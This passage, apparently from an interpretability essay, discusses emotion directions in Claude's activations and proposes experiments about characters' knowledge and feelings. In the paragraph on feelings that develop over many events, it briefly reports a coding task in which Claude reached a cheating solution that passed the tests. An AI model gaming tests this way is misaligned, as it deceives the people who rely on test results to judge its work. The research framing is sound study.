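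So the directions are not permanently tied to either the character or Claude. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which describes the same study, reports that Claude has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, and that those for the current speaker overlap with the directions from third-person stories. Claude can therefore represent two people's emotions in a conversation, but it is less clear whether it can do so reliably in a narrated scene. When Amy puts the duck in her backpack, she is pleased with her good deed and Sam is upset. If the pattern for the most relevant emotion represents Amy's pleasure at that point, it could interfere with an answer about Sam.

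Whether models have feelings of their own is a different question, which these experiments do not settle.

### What a character knows and what happened earlier

The experiments above do not vary what a character knows. In the story about Mark and his dog, the narrator mentions a bleeding stranger whom Mark can't see. A direction for alarm might become active only because the scene would alarm a reader. Researchers could compare three versions of the story: one without the stranger, one where the stranger is hidden from Mark, and one where Mark sees the stranger. If the direction represents Mark's own feeling when the model answers a question about him, it should be about as weak in the second version as in the first. Barenholtz cites a 2024 study that found information about a character's beliefs in a model's activations, so researchers might also be able to change the represented belief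 and see whether the represented emotion changes with it.

These studies also provide little evidence about feelings that develop over many events. The closest evidence comes from one of Anthropic's coding tasks, where the "desperate" direction became more active after each of Claude's failed attempts and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests. But these events happened to Claude, not to a character, and the direction may have been responding only to the latest one.

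The model can still draw on earlier text after a direction fades, so the fading does not show that it has lost track of the character's earlier feeling. A feeling that depends on a previous one is a harder case, such as Leo's relief when he opens the bag and finds the robot. Researchers could check whether a direction for relief becomes active at that moment, and whether it stays inactive when they delete his mother's earlier apology. If both were true, the model would be combining the two events instead of reacting only to the robot.
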